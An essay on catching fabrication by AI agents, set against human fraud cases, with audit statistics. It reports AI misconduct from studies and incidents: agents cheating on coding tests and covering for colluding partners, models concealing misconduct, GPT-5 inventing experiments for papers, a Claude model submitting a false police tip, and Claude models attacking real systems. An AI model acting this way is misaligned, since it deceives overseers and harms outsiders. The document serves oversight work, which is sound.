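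The delay had much to do with Stapel's power over the people who had the evidence. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* reports that when one student kept asking for raw data, Stapel accused the student of doubting his abilities as a renowned professor. He told another, who had found suspicious patterns, that if she wanted a job there she should just write up the results. He was also friends with many of his doctoral students, who had dinner at his house and went to the theatre with him, so questioning the data could feel like a betrayal.

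They also had nobody they could safely tell. National rules barred deans and members of the university's board from serving as confidential adviser on research integrity, but Tilburg had given the job to the rector, one of the most powerful people there. A doctoral student with only a suspicion was unlikely to go to him about a dean whom the board openly favoured. The committees recommended an independent adviser from outside the management.

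### Hwang Woo-suk

In 2005 Hwang Woo-suk was a national hero in South Korea for supposedly cloning human stem cells. Ryu Young-joon, a doctor who had been a key figure in his laboratory for several years, tipped off the television network MBC.

MBC's investigation went badly at first. Other media reported that its producers had used hidden cameras and threatened Hwang's former aides with prosecution, and the network received more than 500,000 angry emails. It apologised, suspended the two producers for a month without pay and took their programme off the air, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*. On the night of 4 December, the two were debating whether to give their material to other journalists when an anonymous scientist posted photographs on Bric, a website for Korean biologists. One showed a supposed clone next to a matching,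 older photograph of a stem cell.

Ryu knew where to look, but he was a single former colleague accusing a national hero. The producers could question other people from the laboratory until attention shifted to the producers' own methods. The photographs were harder to dismiss because anyone could compare them without having to trust the person who had posted them. In January 2006 an investigation by Seoul National University concluded that Hwang had no cloned human stem cells.

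### What insiders need, and what they pay

Stapel's colleagues were in daily contact with him and could compare many results over months, whereas a journal's reviewer sees one paper. They also had access to some of the raw material, and they had consciences and interests of their own. His doctoral students were going to put their names on his data, and ten dissertations written under him turned out to be at least partly fraudulent. The whistleblowers succeeded once they found someone outside Stapel's control who would act. Juan Moreno also had good evidence, in his case against Claas Relotius, but for weeks his editors wouldn't listen.

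Insiders often suffer for speaking up. Ryu received threats, hid with his family for six months and had to leave his job, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Protection for whistle-blowers*. He didn't speak publicly about his role for eight years, and when he did, he received both support and abuse, the Center for Genetics and Society reports. He was preparing for another fight with Hwang, according to Kang's (2023) *Whistleblower recalls price paid for revealing Hwang Woo-suk's scientific misconduct*.

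In the corporate cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees whose names were known said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. That figure is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because these employees exposed very large frauds and because people who lose a job and sue are more likely to be named. In a 2011 survey of American workers, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing of any kind said they faced retaliation. But 46% of those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason, according to the CFA Institute.

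### Asking a model to confess

An agent's log contains much of what a colleague would have seen, but no one comes across it during ordinary work, finds it odd and tells somebody. The model that did the work is one candidate for that role.

In late 2025 OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. The training rewarded the honesty of the confession separately from the quality of the answer, so a model lost nothing by admitting that it had invented a result. The confessions missed little of the models' misbehaviour, according to *Split Personality Training* (2026). The paper also describes another team that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models became more willing to admit to hidden objectives too, although nobody had trained them to do so.

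Training a model to confess could make it worse at its main tasks, because the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting an "honest persona" in a small set of extra weights, which the operator switches on only after the model has answered.

Asking a model to confess has advantages over waiting for a whistleblower. A model has no salary or visa that depends on the person it would expose. An overseer can question it about every report, at any hour, without making an enemy.

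However, a model can confess only to faults it has recognized. The most common fault among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled was a real figure taken from the wrong run. An agent that makes this mistake probably won't confess to it, because it hasn't recognized the figure as wrong.

Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about faults they hadn't been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, admitted to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers, while two newer Qwen models did so once each. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 implanted faults and found that how often models confessed varied greatly with the fault and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no implanted fault gave a specific and sinister confession, and the question largely determined its details.

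Even a moderate rate of false confessions matters when most reports are honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports contain invented citations and the model confesses to 45 of them. If it also confesses falsely in 20% of the other 950, the overseer gets 190 false confessions, and only 19% of all the confessions are true. With a false confession rate of 2.5%, about 65% are true. (These rates are illustrative, since the study asked about general habits rather than particular reports.)

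Asking a model general questions seems to be a poor way to learn what it will do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and predicted their own behaviour. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.16 when the question was about AI assistants in general, which suggests that the models were describing a typical assistant rather than themselves.

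This is weaker evidence against confessions than it looks, because a model that has just finished a task can still read its own record of it, while a model predicting its behavior has no such record. An overseer should therefore ask about the particular run, for example which numbers in a table the agent did not compute from the data file. The answer should name a file or step that a checker can look up in the log, which will expose most false confessions.

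Like rerunning a task, asking the same question repeatedly can produce the same mistake each time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to models from two families, then had each model answer every question three more times. One model gave nine wrong answers and repeated four of them all three times. The other gave eight and repeated two. Asking the models how sure they were was a much better way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers used agreement between the repeats. But in a small test on claims in biographies, which are more like the contents of a report, confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims.

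### Agents that report other agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, so another agent may see the fabrication. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 teamwork tasks. In 30 tasks about reporting misconduct, a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along with it. The model passed if it reported the facts to the person accountable for the result. In another 30, the model took over from a weaker one that had cheated on tests or written a false record, and it had to check the work, repair it and tell the team.

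| Model | Reported a teammate's misconduct | Dealt properly with inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 57% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 56% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 7% |

The perfect scores are impressive, but the scripted teammate made the misconduct easy to notice by asking for help with it. Stapel never asked his students to help him invent data. The test with inherited work is closer to the students' situation because the model had to inspect a record that looked finished. Several leading models did much worse on it, though in some of those failures the model may have noticed the problem and repaired it poorly. Wu and colleagues also found that misconduct in larger teams could go unreported because agents didn't inspect everything.

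Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, got very different results. They tested seven models in 420 teams, each with three copies of one model and a scripted fourth member. Each copy had a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so it could not pass honestly. In a third of the teams, the scripted member announced in the team chat that it had cheated on its own task and that "everyone does it".

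Only about 30% of the agents in those teams mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Telling them that a human auditor read the chat made almost no difference (31% against 29%). The two Claude models mentioned the cheating about 87% to 97% of the time, while the other five models did so 0% to 20% of the time.

Two of those five, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had reported misconduct in 94% and 82% of Wu and colleagues' tests. So the low rates can't simply mean that these models are unable or unwilling to report. Ozer and colleagues had told the agents to work alone and not discuss their tasks, and nobody had asked them to watch each other, so an agent that wrote only about its own code was arguably following instructions.

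An overseer can therefore learn more from agents by asking them directly. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small exploratory test of this with one model, GPT-6 Luna. Agents with a history of colluding approved their partner's work without seeing any evidence in 50 of 60 cases, while fresh agents did so in 5 of 60. But when an auditor asked, none of them covered for their partner, and they said the partner's log had never arrived. The simplest way to use this is to end every agent's task by asking what it checked in the other agents' work and what it took on trust.

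Agents also influence each other's honesty. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 63% of agents cheated when the scripted member was silent, 66% when it said it had cheated, and 56% when it said it had reported the faulty test. Among the agents that cheated, hearing that the scripted member had cheated too raised the share that called cheating normal from 3% to 14%. Some of Stapel's co-authors similarly defended their sloppy methods by telling the committees that everyone they worked with did the same.

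A team of copies of one model is also a poor substitute for a group of colleagues. Copies make correlated errors. They also share inclinations, so if one is unlikely to report cheating, the others probably are too. Suppose two of seven models report a colleague's cheating 92% of the time and the other five do so 5% of the time, which gives roughly the average that Ozer and colleagues found. With three agents, each drawn at random from the seven, the chance that at least one reports is about 66%. With three copies of one randomly chosen model, it is about 39%, and with three copies of a model that rarely reports, it is 14%.

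Agents also have no separate reason to report the truth unless someone gives them one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes whistleblower agents that earn a bounty when an overseer verifies their reports. Some would work in the team, and others would only read its messages and shared files. The bounty resembles the rewards for employees who expose healthcare fraud. It would need a penalty for false alarms, as would a rival's score for finding faults.

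### People who work beside agents

Little seems to have been published on how often people who work with AI agents notice fabrication, or what happens when they report it. The nearest comparison may be with Stapel's collaborators, and it isn't encouraging. Many of them regarded his handling of the data as a favour because it spared them the dullest part of the work. At Groningen, where he worked before Tilburg, some doctoral students were jealous of those whose data he had handled. A researcher who asks an agent to collect and analyse data, and gets a neat table an hour later, has much the same reason to be grateful and as little contact with the raw material.

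An organisation can restore some of that contact by having a person do a small part of the work. For the nurses' survey, someone could enter ten questionnaires by hand and later look for those ten rows in the agent's file. If an agent runs experiments, a colleague could run one in fifty. These people will also learn what normal results look like, which Stapel's students had little chance to do because they received finished data.

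Employees who doubt an agent's report still need someone to tell, because raising the doubt may embarrass the manager who bought the agent or the team whose deadline depends on it. The adviser who hears these doubts should be outside that team and shouldn't require proof, since the adviser can get the full log and the employee often can't.

With agents, this method loses its best feature, which is that someone may object without being asked. Asking an agent directly partly makes up for this and takes a few seconds, so an overseer may as well ask after every task. Models sometimes conceal misconduct, so a denial should never replace a check of the log. An admission that points to a particular file or step is much more useful than a denial because it shows where to start checking.

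## Auditing at random and deciding how much to check

Insiders can report only what they notice, and Scott Reuben's colleagues noticed very little for 13 years. Reuben was an anaesthetist at Baystate Medical Center in Springfield, Massachusetts, and an authority on combining drugs to relieve pain after surgery. In spring 2008, the hospital's chief academic officer, Hal Jenson, checked summaries of studies as the hospital prepared for its annual research week. Two of Reuben's studies seemed to have no approval from the hospital's ethics board, according to Anesthesiology News' *Routine Audit Uncovered Reuben Fraud* (2009).

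The lack of approval could have had an innocent explanation, because when several hospitals share a trial, often only those that enrol patients approve it. Jenson had a colleague ask Reuben about it anyway. The board had approved nothing because Reuben had invented some or all of the data. The hospital then examined his other work and found made-up data in 21 papers, according to WBUR's *Mass. Doctor Allegedly Faked Studies* (2009). It couldn't check many of his older studies because the records had gaps.

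Steven Dunn, a doctor in the same practice, told Anesthesiology News that the fraud was simple and hard to detect. If a colleague says he has data on seven patients, few doctors will reply that they never saw him treat them. Jenson could compare the summaries with approvals that Reuben didn't control, so he didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. This was a routine check for one event rather than a random draw, but Jenson needed no reason to suspect Reuben, which is the most useful feature of a random audit.

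### Why random audits are rare in science

Random audits matter most for fabrications that nobody will complain about. No one is likely to complain about an invented survey of 400 nurses, but it has the same chance of being checked in a random audit as a quotation from the mayor. Auditors can also use the results to estimate how common fabrication is, which they can't do from a list of caught cases.

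*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) mentions a 1988 proposal for journal editors to audit submitted papers at random, and a scheme by the Irish science funder to check laboratories' data. But few scientists face such an audit.

Money and expertise are two of the reasons. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes a team of psychologists who wanted an outside audit of their own project but couldn't afford the firms they contacted, probably because those firms set their prices for drug trials. They asked a panel of experts to suggest auditors instead, and acknowledge that this could lead to conflicts of interest. *Addressing researcher fraud* adds that most academics have no experience of audits that consider fraud. If asked to do one, they will probably write something closer to a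 peer review than an examination of documents.

Medicine is a partial exception. The US National Cancer Institute's trials get regular audits, as *Effectiveness of data auditing as a tool to reinforce good research* notes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects some of the sites that test new drugs. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counts 2,836 routine inspections between 2017 and 2023, of which nine, or 0.3%, ended in the most serious category.

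That figure is a poor measure of how often trial data are false. The FDA chooses sites by risk rather than at random, and it normally announces routine visits, which gives a site time to tidy its files. The categories also cover rule violations in general, not just fabrication. Most of the agency's serious findings come from inspections that follow a complaint or another specific concern.

Readers of a paper may never learn that inspectors found problems in the trial behind it. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) examined 78 publications from trials with significant violations, and only three mentioned the violations.

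Barnett and colleagues simulated 100 laboratories to estimate how much auditing would be enough. The most productive laboratories were the most likely to have successors that copied their habits, so careless work spread. Without audits, only 0.2% of the simulations avoided a collapse into the highest possible rate of false findings. When auditors examined 1.94% of papers, 95% did. The estimated cost was $169 per published paper, or about $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

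However, nearly all of the benefit depended on the assumption that audited laboratories, and those connected to them, would then work more carefully. When Barnett and colleagues removed this reaction, audits prevented the collapse in only 0.4% of simulations. They also say they don't see audits as a way to catch fraudsters. An AI model already in use won't become more careful after someone audits another copy, so the overseer has to change the model's instructions, retrain it or replace it. Audits of agents are therefore mainly useful for finding fabrications and measuring how often they occur.

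### How many claims to check

Suppose an agent's report has 40 citations, two of them invented, and an overseer checks n of them at random. The first invented citation escapes if it is among the 40 − n that nobody checks. The second must then be among the other 39 − n unchecked citations, out of 39 that remain. This gives

chance of missing both = (40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39

| Citations checked | Chance of finding at least one |
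|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 31 | 95% |

A spot check of five will usually pass this report. An overseer who wants 95% confidence has to check 31 of the 40 and may as well check them all. So random sampling is a weak way to clear a single report, at least when each check takes little effort.

It works better on a large stream of reports. If a share p of all claims is false and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − p)^n. With 1% of claims false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of at least one find. If the checker recognises only a share r of the false claims, the formula becomes

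chance of finding nothing = (1 − p × r)^n

With a recall of 84.4%, the overseer needs 354 checks instead of 299. For 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 / (p × r), where p is the share of claims that are false and r is the checker's recall. If one claim in 1,000 is false, even a perfect checker needs about 3,000 checks.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the agent never invents anything. If 299 checks find no invented claims, the overseer can be fairly confident that the agent invents fewer than 1% of its claims, but an organisation that publishes 10,000 claims a year could still be publishing dozens of invented ones.

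The calculation treats each claim as independent, but an agent's inventions may well cluster, for example when its search tool breaks. Suppose one report in 20 is bad and a fifth of the citations in a bad report are invented, so the overall rate is still 1%. An overseer who checks all 30 citations in each of ten reports has only a 40% chance of including a bad report. Spreading the same 300 checks over 300 reports, one citation in each, gives a 95% chance of finding an invented one.

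### How false alarms multiply

An overseer with thousands of citations will probably use an AI checker for the first pass, and then has to deal with its false alarms. The citation test by Liu and colleagues provides figures for estimating how many to expect. F1 combines precision and recall, so anyone who knows F1 and recall can recover the precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

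GPT-5's recall of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% give a precision of 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550), or 40.8%, which matches the published figure.

That precision applies only to the mix of true and false citations in the test. To use it elsewhere, one has to know that the percentages count passages rather than whole excerpts. Each passage is a citation, a quotation or a statement of what a court decided. (If the percentages counted excerpts, GPT-5 would have falsely flagged more excerpts than there were clean ones.) The team planted only one kind of error in any citation, so recall is roughly the share of citations with planted errors that were caught, but a single correct citation can produce more than one false alarm.

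About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were false (1,107 of 4,499). If the part used for testing had the same mix, 1,000 citations would include 246 false ones, and GPT-5 would find 208 of them. At a precision of 40.8%, it would also wrongly flag about 301 of the 754 correct citations, or 40 per 100. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives about six per 100.

If those two rates stay the same while false citations become rarer, precision falls steeply:

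| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5's flags that are right | Claude Opus 4.8's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6%, as in the test | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

If 1% of citations were false, GPT-5 would flag 404 of every 1,000 citations, and eight of those flags would be correct. A person who checked 404 citations at random would find about four false ones, so GPT-5 would only double the number found for the same effort. Claude would flag about 70 citations, six of them correctly, while 70 random checks would usually find one false citation or none. For checking a mostly honest agent, the checker that raises fewer flags is much better, even though it misses more false citations.

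The false alarm rates would differ somewhat in practice. Claude wrongly flagged 11% of the real citations that the free legal database lacked, so a fuller database should reduce false alarms. Some apparent false alarms were also correct. The checkers found more than ten of the lawyers' own typing errors in the original briefs, which the team then relabelled as real errors. But when fabrication is rare, a checker would have to be extremely precise before anyone could treat a flag as proof.

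### Repeated exposure

If each invented story has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the writer's overall chance of being caught grows with each new one. The New Republic found 27 invented stories among Stephen Glass's articles. At that rate of detection, a writer with that many would have a 25% chance (0.95^27) of escaping every time, and so a 75% chance of being caught at least once.

The length of time Reuben's fraud went undetected is consistent with this arithmetic. In Scientific American's *A Medical Madoff*, Jenson said that the hospital's researchers published about 200 studies a year and that it might have audited only 5% of them. If the hospital had chosen papers at random at that rate, it would have had a 34% chance of auditing none of his 21 fraudulent papers.

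The chances aren't independent, though. Editors who trust a star reporter may check none of his stories, so the average detection rate can be 5% while the rate for the person who most needs checking is near zero. A random draw prevents this as long as nobody can exempt a favourite.

An agent that someone uses only once gets little of this exposure. A client who notices one odd reference may assume it was a one-time mistake and try another product next time. A thousand clients could have the same experience with the same model without knowing about each other.

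### Pooling evidence across copies

Overseers can regain the benefit of repeated exposure by pooling their results. Suppose 27 clients each receive a report with one fabricated claim, and each has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one client notices is again 75%, but this helps the others only if they hear about it.

Catching one fabrication by an AI agent is also much more informative than catching one by a journalist. When the New Republic caught Glass, it learned little about the honesty of his colleagues. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a fabrication by one is evidence that the others may fabricate too, especially those doing similar work with similar instructions and tools. The FDA applies a related principle to drug companies. Once a company has committed fraud, the agency expects the company's internal review to identify every instance in its applications,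 but still conducts its own investigation.

Pooling results is useful even when no team finds a false citation. If 20 teams each check 15 citations from the same agent and find no false ones, each team alone can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of false citations is below about 18%. Together they have 300 clean checks and can put the rate below 1% with the same confidence.

The record should keep each version of a model separate, because a new version may behave differently. At the rates that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, an auditor whose checks never miss a false citation would need 243 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one from the best mid-2024 version, and 45 for GPT-5.1. A rate averaged over both versions would be wrong for each. The record should also include the agent's tools and type of task, since a model that cites court cases accurately may still invent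 measurements when a download fails.

More evidence also makes an imperfect check more useful. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certifies too few claims for anyone to judge a single paper, but its results for 99 papers were enough to tell the agents apart. In Barnett and colleagues' simulation, audits prevented the collapse 71% of the time when they covered only laboratories with at least 50 papers, compared with 40% when the minimum was 25. With fewer papers to judge, auditors sometimes removed good laboratories that had been unlucky.

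The main obstacle is that companies may not want competitors or customers to see what their agents got wrong. They could share just the number of claims they checked and the number that were false, along with the agent's version and the kind of task. They would also have to report the checks that found no errors, because readers can't calculate an error rate from the failures alone.

### Where to spend the effort

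An overseer should check the claims with the highest stakes first. With time to check ten of a report's 40 citations, the overseer could check the four that support the main recommendation and draw six at random from the other 36. If the two invented citations are equally likely to be anywhere in the report, the chance of finding at least one is 44%, the same as if all ten were drawn at random.

The ten are no longer a simple random sample, however. Each of the six citations drawn at random represents six of the 36, so if one is false, the best estimate is about six false citations in the report, rather than the four that "one in ten" would suggest. (An estimate from six checks is very rough, which is another reason to pool.)

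The random part also has to be unpredictable. The overseer should draw the sample after the agent's last edit, and the agent shouldn't be able to see or influence the draw. If a checker always opens the first five links or skips paywalled sources, the agent can fabricate claims where they won't be checked. If the draw picks a source that the checker can't obtain, the checker should record it as "unresolved" rather than swap it for an easier one, which would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

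Some checks should go back to the original data. The recall in the sampling formula depends on the kind of fabrication, and for some kinds a quick check has a recall of zero. For example, if an agent invents survey answers and then counts them correctly, comparing its reports with its data files will never expose the fabrication, however many reports the overseer samples. John Carlisle found false data much more often in trials for which he had patient records. Even allowing for how he chose those trials, this is a good reason not to rely only on quick checks. An overseer with ten hours might spend five on 300 one-minute lookups and the other five tracing five claims to the original data, at an hour each.

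A random sample small enough to be practical will miss some fabrications. Suppose a report has 40 citations, and all are accurate except the nurses' survey, on which the recommendation depends. Checking ten citations at random would miss the survey three times in four. A year of clean samples might correctly show that the agent rarely invents anything, and the hospital would still change its shifts because of a survey that never took place. The overseer has to check the survey whether or not it is in the random sample, because the recommendation depends on it.

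A sample of sentences from an agent's report also can't include anything the agent left out, such as the failed runs behind its best score. To find omissions, the overseer can pick runs at random from the log instead and check what the report says about each.

Random audits suit AI agents better than they suited laboratories, because the overseer usually has the records already and can check them without hiring a team of professors for a month. An organisation that uses agents regularly should keep running a small audit even when nobody has complained, since this is the best way to learn how much its other checks miss. For a single important report, it should concentrate its checking on the claims that support the conclusion.

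## Acting on a first suspicion

An audit, a complaint or a failed check gives an overseer only a suspicion, and many fabricators have carried on after being suspected. Nobody with power over Yoshitaka Fujii followed up the letter about his data in 2000, and editors at Der Spiegel disbelieved Juan Moreno's warnings for weeks. The New York Times did respond to warnings about its reporter Jayson Blair, but for years it didn't check whether his stories were true.

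### The warnings about Jayson Blair

Blair came to the Times as an intern in 1998 and became a full-time reporter the next year. *All About The Retrospect* (Rosen, 2003) reports that his stories needed nearly 50 corrections in four years. In April 2002 the metropolitan editor, Jonathan Landman, wrote to newsroom administrators: "We have to stop Jayson from writing for the Times. Right now." Howell Raines, the executive editor, later said that neither he nor the managing editor had seen the message.

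The paper warned Blair that he could lose his job, and he took a short leave. When he returned, his editors supervised him closely and his work became more accurate. By the end of the year he was the lead reporter covering a series of sniper attacks around Washington. According to *The Jayson Blair Affair* (Rieder, 2003), nobody had told his new editors about his record.

A falling number of corrections is weak evidence that a reporter isn't inventing things, because a newspaper usually prints a correction only after someone notices a mistake and reports it. The Boston Globe, where Blair had worked earlier, found only one correction and one clarification for his more than 80 stories, yet he had apparently faked an interview with the mayor of Washington for that paper. Close supervision makes sense for a reporter who is careless.

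Blair's sniper scoops relied on anonymous sources. Robert Horan, a Virginia prosecutor, called a news conference to say one of the stories was "dead wrong", but he wouldn't say which parts because he didn't want to discuss evidence in public. The Times stood by the story, and Blair's editors didn't ask him who his sources were. When Horan later read about more evidence that didn't exist, he didn't bother to complain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Subjects Seem Unfazed by a Reporter’s Misdeeds*. A few months before the news conference, the athletic director at Kent State University had phoned Blair and the sports department more than a dozen times about an invented quotation. He spoke to Blair once, briefly, and nobody else called back.

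Many of the people Blair misdescribed didn't complain. He wrote that a wounded marine had a girlfriend, which was false, but the marine's family laughed about it and decided that a correction wasn't worth pursuing. Donald Nelson, a coal miner whom Blair described reading a soldier's letter at his kitchen table, didn't know the article existed. Blair wrote as if he had spent a day at Michael and Martha Gardner's home, though he had talked to them only by phone. They sent the paper a letter thanking him, which an editor could easily have taken as confirmation of the visit.

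The paper's own records also contradicted Blair. Nieman Reports notes that he claimed expenses for a meal in Washington with a receipt from a Brooklyn restaurant. An administrative assistant checked his expenses, rather than an editor who knew where he was supposed to be.

On 25 April 2003 Macarena Hernández, a reporter at the San Antonio Express-News, read Blair's story about the mother of a soldier missing in Iraq. Hernández had recently interviewed the same woman for four hours and recognised details from her own reporting. Blair also wrote that some new furniture was on the patio. Hernández had seen it indoors, still in boxes, and when she went back to the house it wasn't on the patio. The editor of the Express-News complained to the Times, and Blair resigned on 1 May.

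Horan had asked the Times to believe him over its own reporter without saying what was wrong, but the Express-News could point to two published articles that anyone could compare.

A team of Times journalists then spent a week on the 73 national articles Blair had written since October 2002 and found problems in 36. Spot checks of more than 600 earlier stories revealed further possible fabrications. The Independent reported that Blair had falsified his expenses to make it seem he was travelling when he was at home. Once the editors asked whether he had been where he said he was, they found out within days.

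The Times also set up a committee to review how it ran its newsroom. The committee's three outside journalists criticised "a misguided pattern of tough supervision and lenient forgiveness", according to PBS NewsHour's *New York Times Creates New Public Editor Position* (2003). Blair had received a merit raise during the months when he was inventing stories, the Southeast Missourian reported. The committee wanted to end the paper's "failure to share warning signs", as Nieman Reports' *The Siegal Committee Report* puts it. Landman had part of the evidence, as did the assistant who saw the receipts and the editors who heard from Horan. An organisation that uses agents can avoid this by keeping one list of every flag, including dismissed ones.

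### AI reviewers that raise concerns and accept anyway

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments nobody had run, then had three other OpenAI models review them. The researchers set the pass mark to match the acceptance rate of a leading AI conference, about 32%. When GPT-5 claimed extraordinary improvements over earlier methods, the reviewers accepted 67% of its papers. With a slightly lower pass mark, they accepted 82%.

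One reviewer, o3, flagged integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of the invented papers, depending on which tricks GPT-5 had used. But it still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The other two reviewers flagged too few papers for their results to mean much.

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 invented papers and 50 real ones. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%. The acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%, although some of the additional accepted papers may have been real.

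o3's tendency not to act on its own concerns was partly justified, because they were often mistaken. In the second test it flagged 82% of the invented papers, but rejecting every flagged paper would also have rejected 45% of the real ones. Asking for the data is a better response to an uncertain flag, but these reviewers had no way to do that. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag, and allowing authors to appeal.

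Those reviewers date from 2025. In 2026, Nguyen and Bagci ran a similar test with three newer Claude models and 60 real papers. They changed five numbers in each paper's text to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. For two of the three models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

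Quoting a wrong number doesn't prove that the reviewer recognised it as wrong, because a summary may just repeat it. The scores also barely changed when the damage was much worse. When Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments and every table, the largest model lowered its score by about 6 points and the smallest didn't lower its score at all. In a pilot, however, a model that saw the original and altered papers side by side usually preferred the original. So a reviewer may be able to tell which paper is better and still give both about the same score.

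An overall score also lets good writing make up for invented data. If a reviewer gives a paper 9 out of 10 for each of four qualities and 1 for the soundness of its evidence, the average is 7.4. An overseer should therefore keep flags separate from scores and hold back a flagged report until someone has looked at the evidence.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases.

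CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, and published a report on the incident that Friday. The tip had been marked as spam. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

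The police had the strongest reason to find out that the tip was false, but they couldn't see what Claude had been doing when it wrote the tip. Anthropic ran the exercise and could find out, but it had less reason to check because it wasn't investigating the murder. A program that listed every form the model submitted could probably have found the tip the same day. When an agent can send messages or submit forms to outsiders, its overseer should check those actions as they happen, because someone may rely on them before a later audit.

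### What to do after the first flag

According to Poynter, newsrooms have had a standard routine since the Blair case. The editor asks the reporter to explain and to say whether there are other problems, then searches all of the reporter's stories. With an agent, it is better to start with the evidence, because the agent's explanation proves little and its log may not be kept.

1. Save the log. Copy the harness's record, the data files and the instructions, and note the versions of the model and its tools. Do this before questioning the agent or letting it revise the report.
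2. Confirm the problem with a second method. If a citation checker raised the flag, open the source. If an average looked impossible, recompute it from the data. Don't rely on new evidence from the agent.
3. Find out what kind of fault it is. The 62% for the nurses' survey might be a typing error for 26%, a real figure from the doctors' survey, or the output of a program that made up the answers. If the log can't settle this, record the cause as unknown.
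4. Search other work by the same model with the same setup, starting with reports that people have already acted on.
5. Correct the report and every copy of it, including summaries and any later reports that used the number.
6. Tell the people affected, such as anyone the report misquoted and anyone who made a decision based on it. They shouldn't have to wait for the full investigation.

The second step is needed because fabricators also invent evidence to defend themselves. In 2022 USA Today removed 23 stories by a reporter who had made up sources and then produced false evidence of her reporting, including an audio recording. A person familiar with the investigation told Poynter that the reporter might have survived an earlier complaint by using false evidence. An AI agent can write a convincing fake transcript or data file in seconds.

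The kind of fault determines how far to search. Suppose that 5% of agent setups are bad and invent something in 20% of their reports, while the rest do so in 0.1%. If an overseer picks one report at random and confirms an invention in it, the chance that it came from a bad setup is

0.05 × 0.20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 91%

One confirmed invention therefore justifies a wide search. A typing error is much weaker evidence. If bad setups make one in 10% of their reports and the others in 5%, finding an error raises the chance of a bad setup only from 5% to about 10%. This may be why the Times could live with nearly 50 corrections but not with one stolen story. (The rates are illustrative.)

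A search can cover far more of an agent's work than a newspaper could review by hand. In 2026, after Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four incidents it describes came from tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An overseer who searched only by model would have found it harder to see what the incidents had in common.

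The investigators should also test the explanation they settle on. In this case, the obvious explanation was that the models believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and reran Claude Mythos 5 on it. The model still attacked, so the mistaken instructions couldn't be the whole explanation. An overseer can test an explanation for a fabricated survey the same way, by replaying the task with the deadline removed or the broken search tool repaired.

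### Who should decide

The people who investigate often have reasons to find little. An editor has to defend the newspaper's reputation and perhaps a past decision to promote the reporter. A university may lose grants and a famous professor. An AI company wants to sell its model, and the manager who bought the agent has to justify the purchase.

After the Blair scandal, the publisher of the Times said that Blair was responsible and asked people not to demonise the executives. The three outside journalists on the committee instead described "a series of management and operational breakdowns". Blair was certainly to blame, but the outsiders' explanation was more useful for catching the next fabricator.

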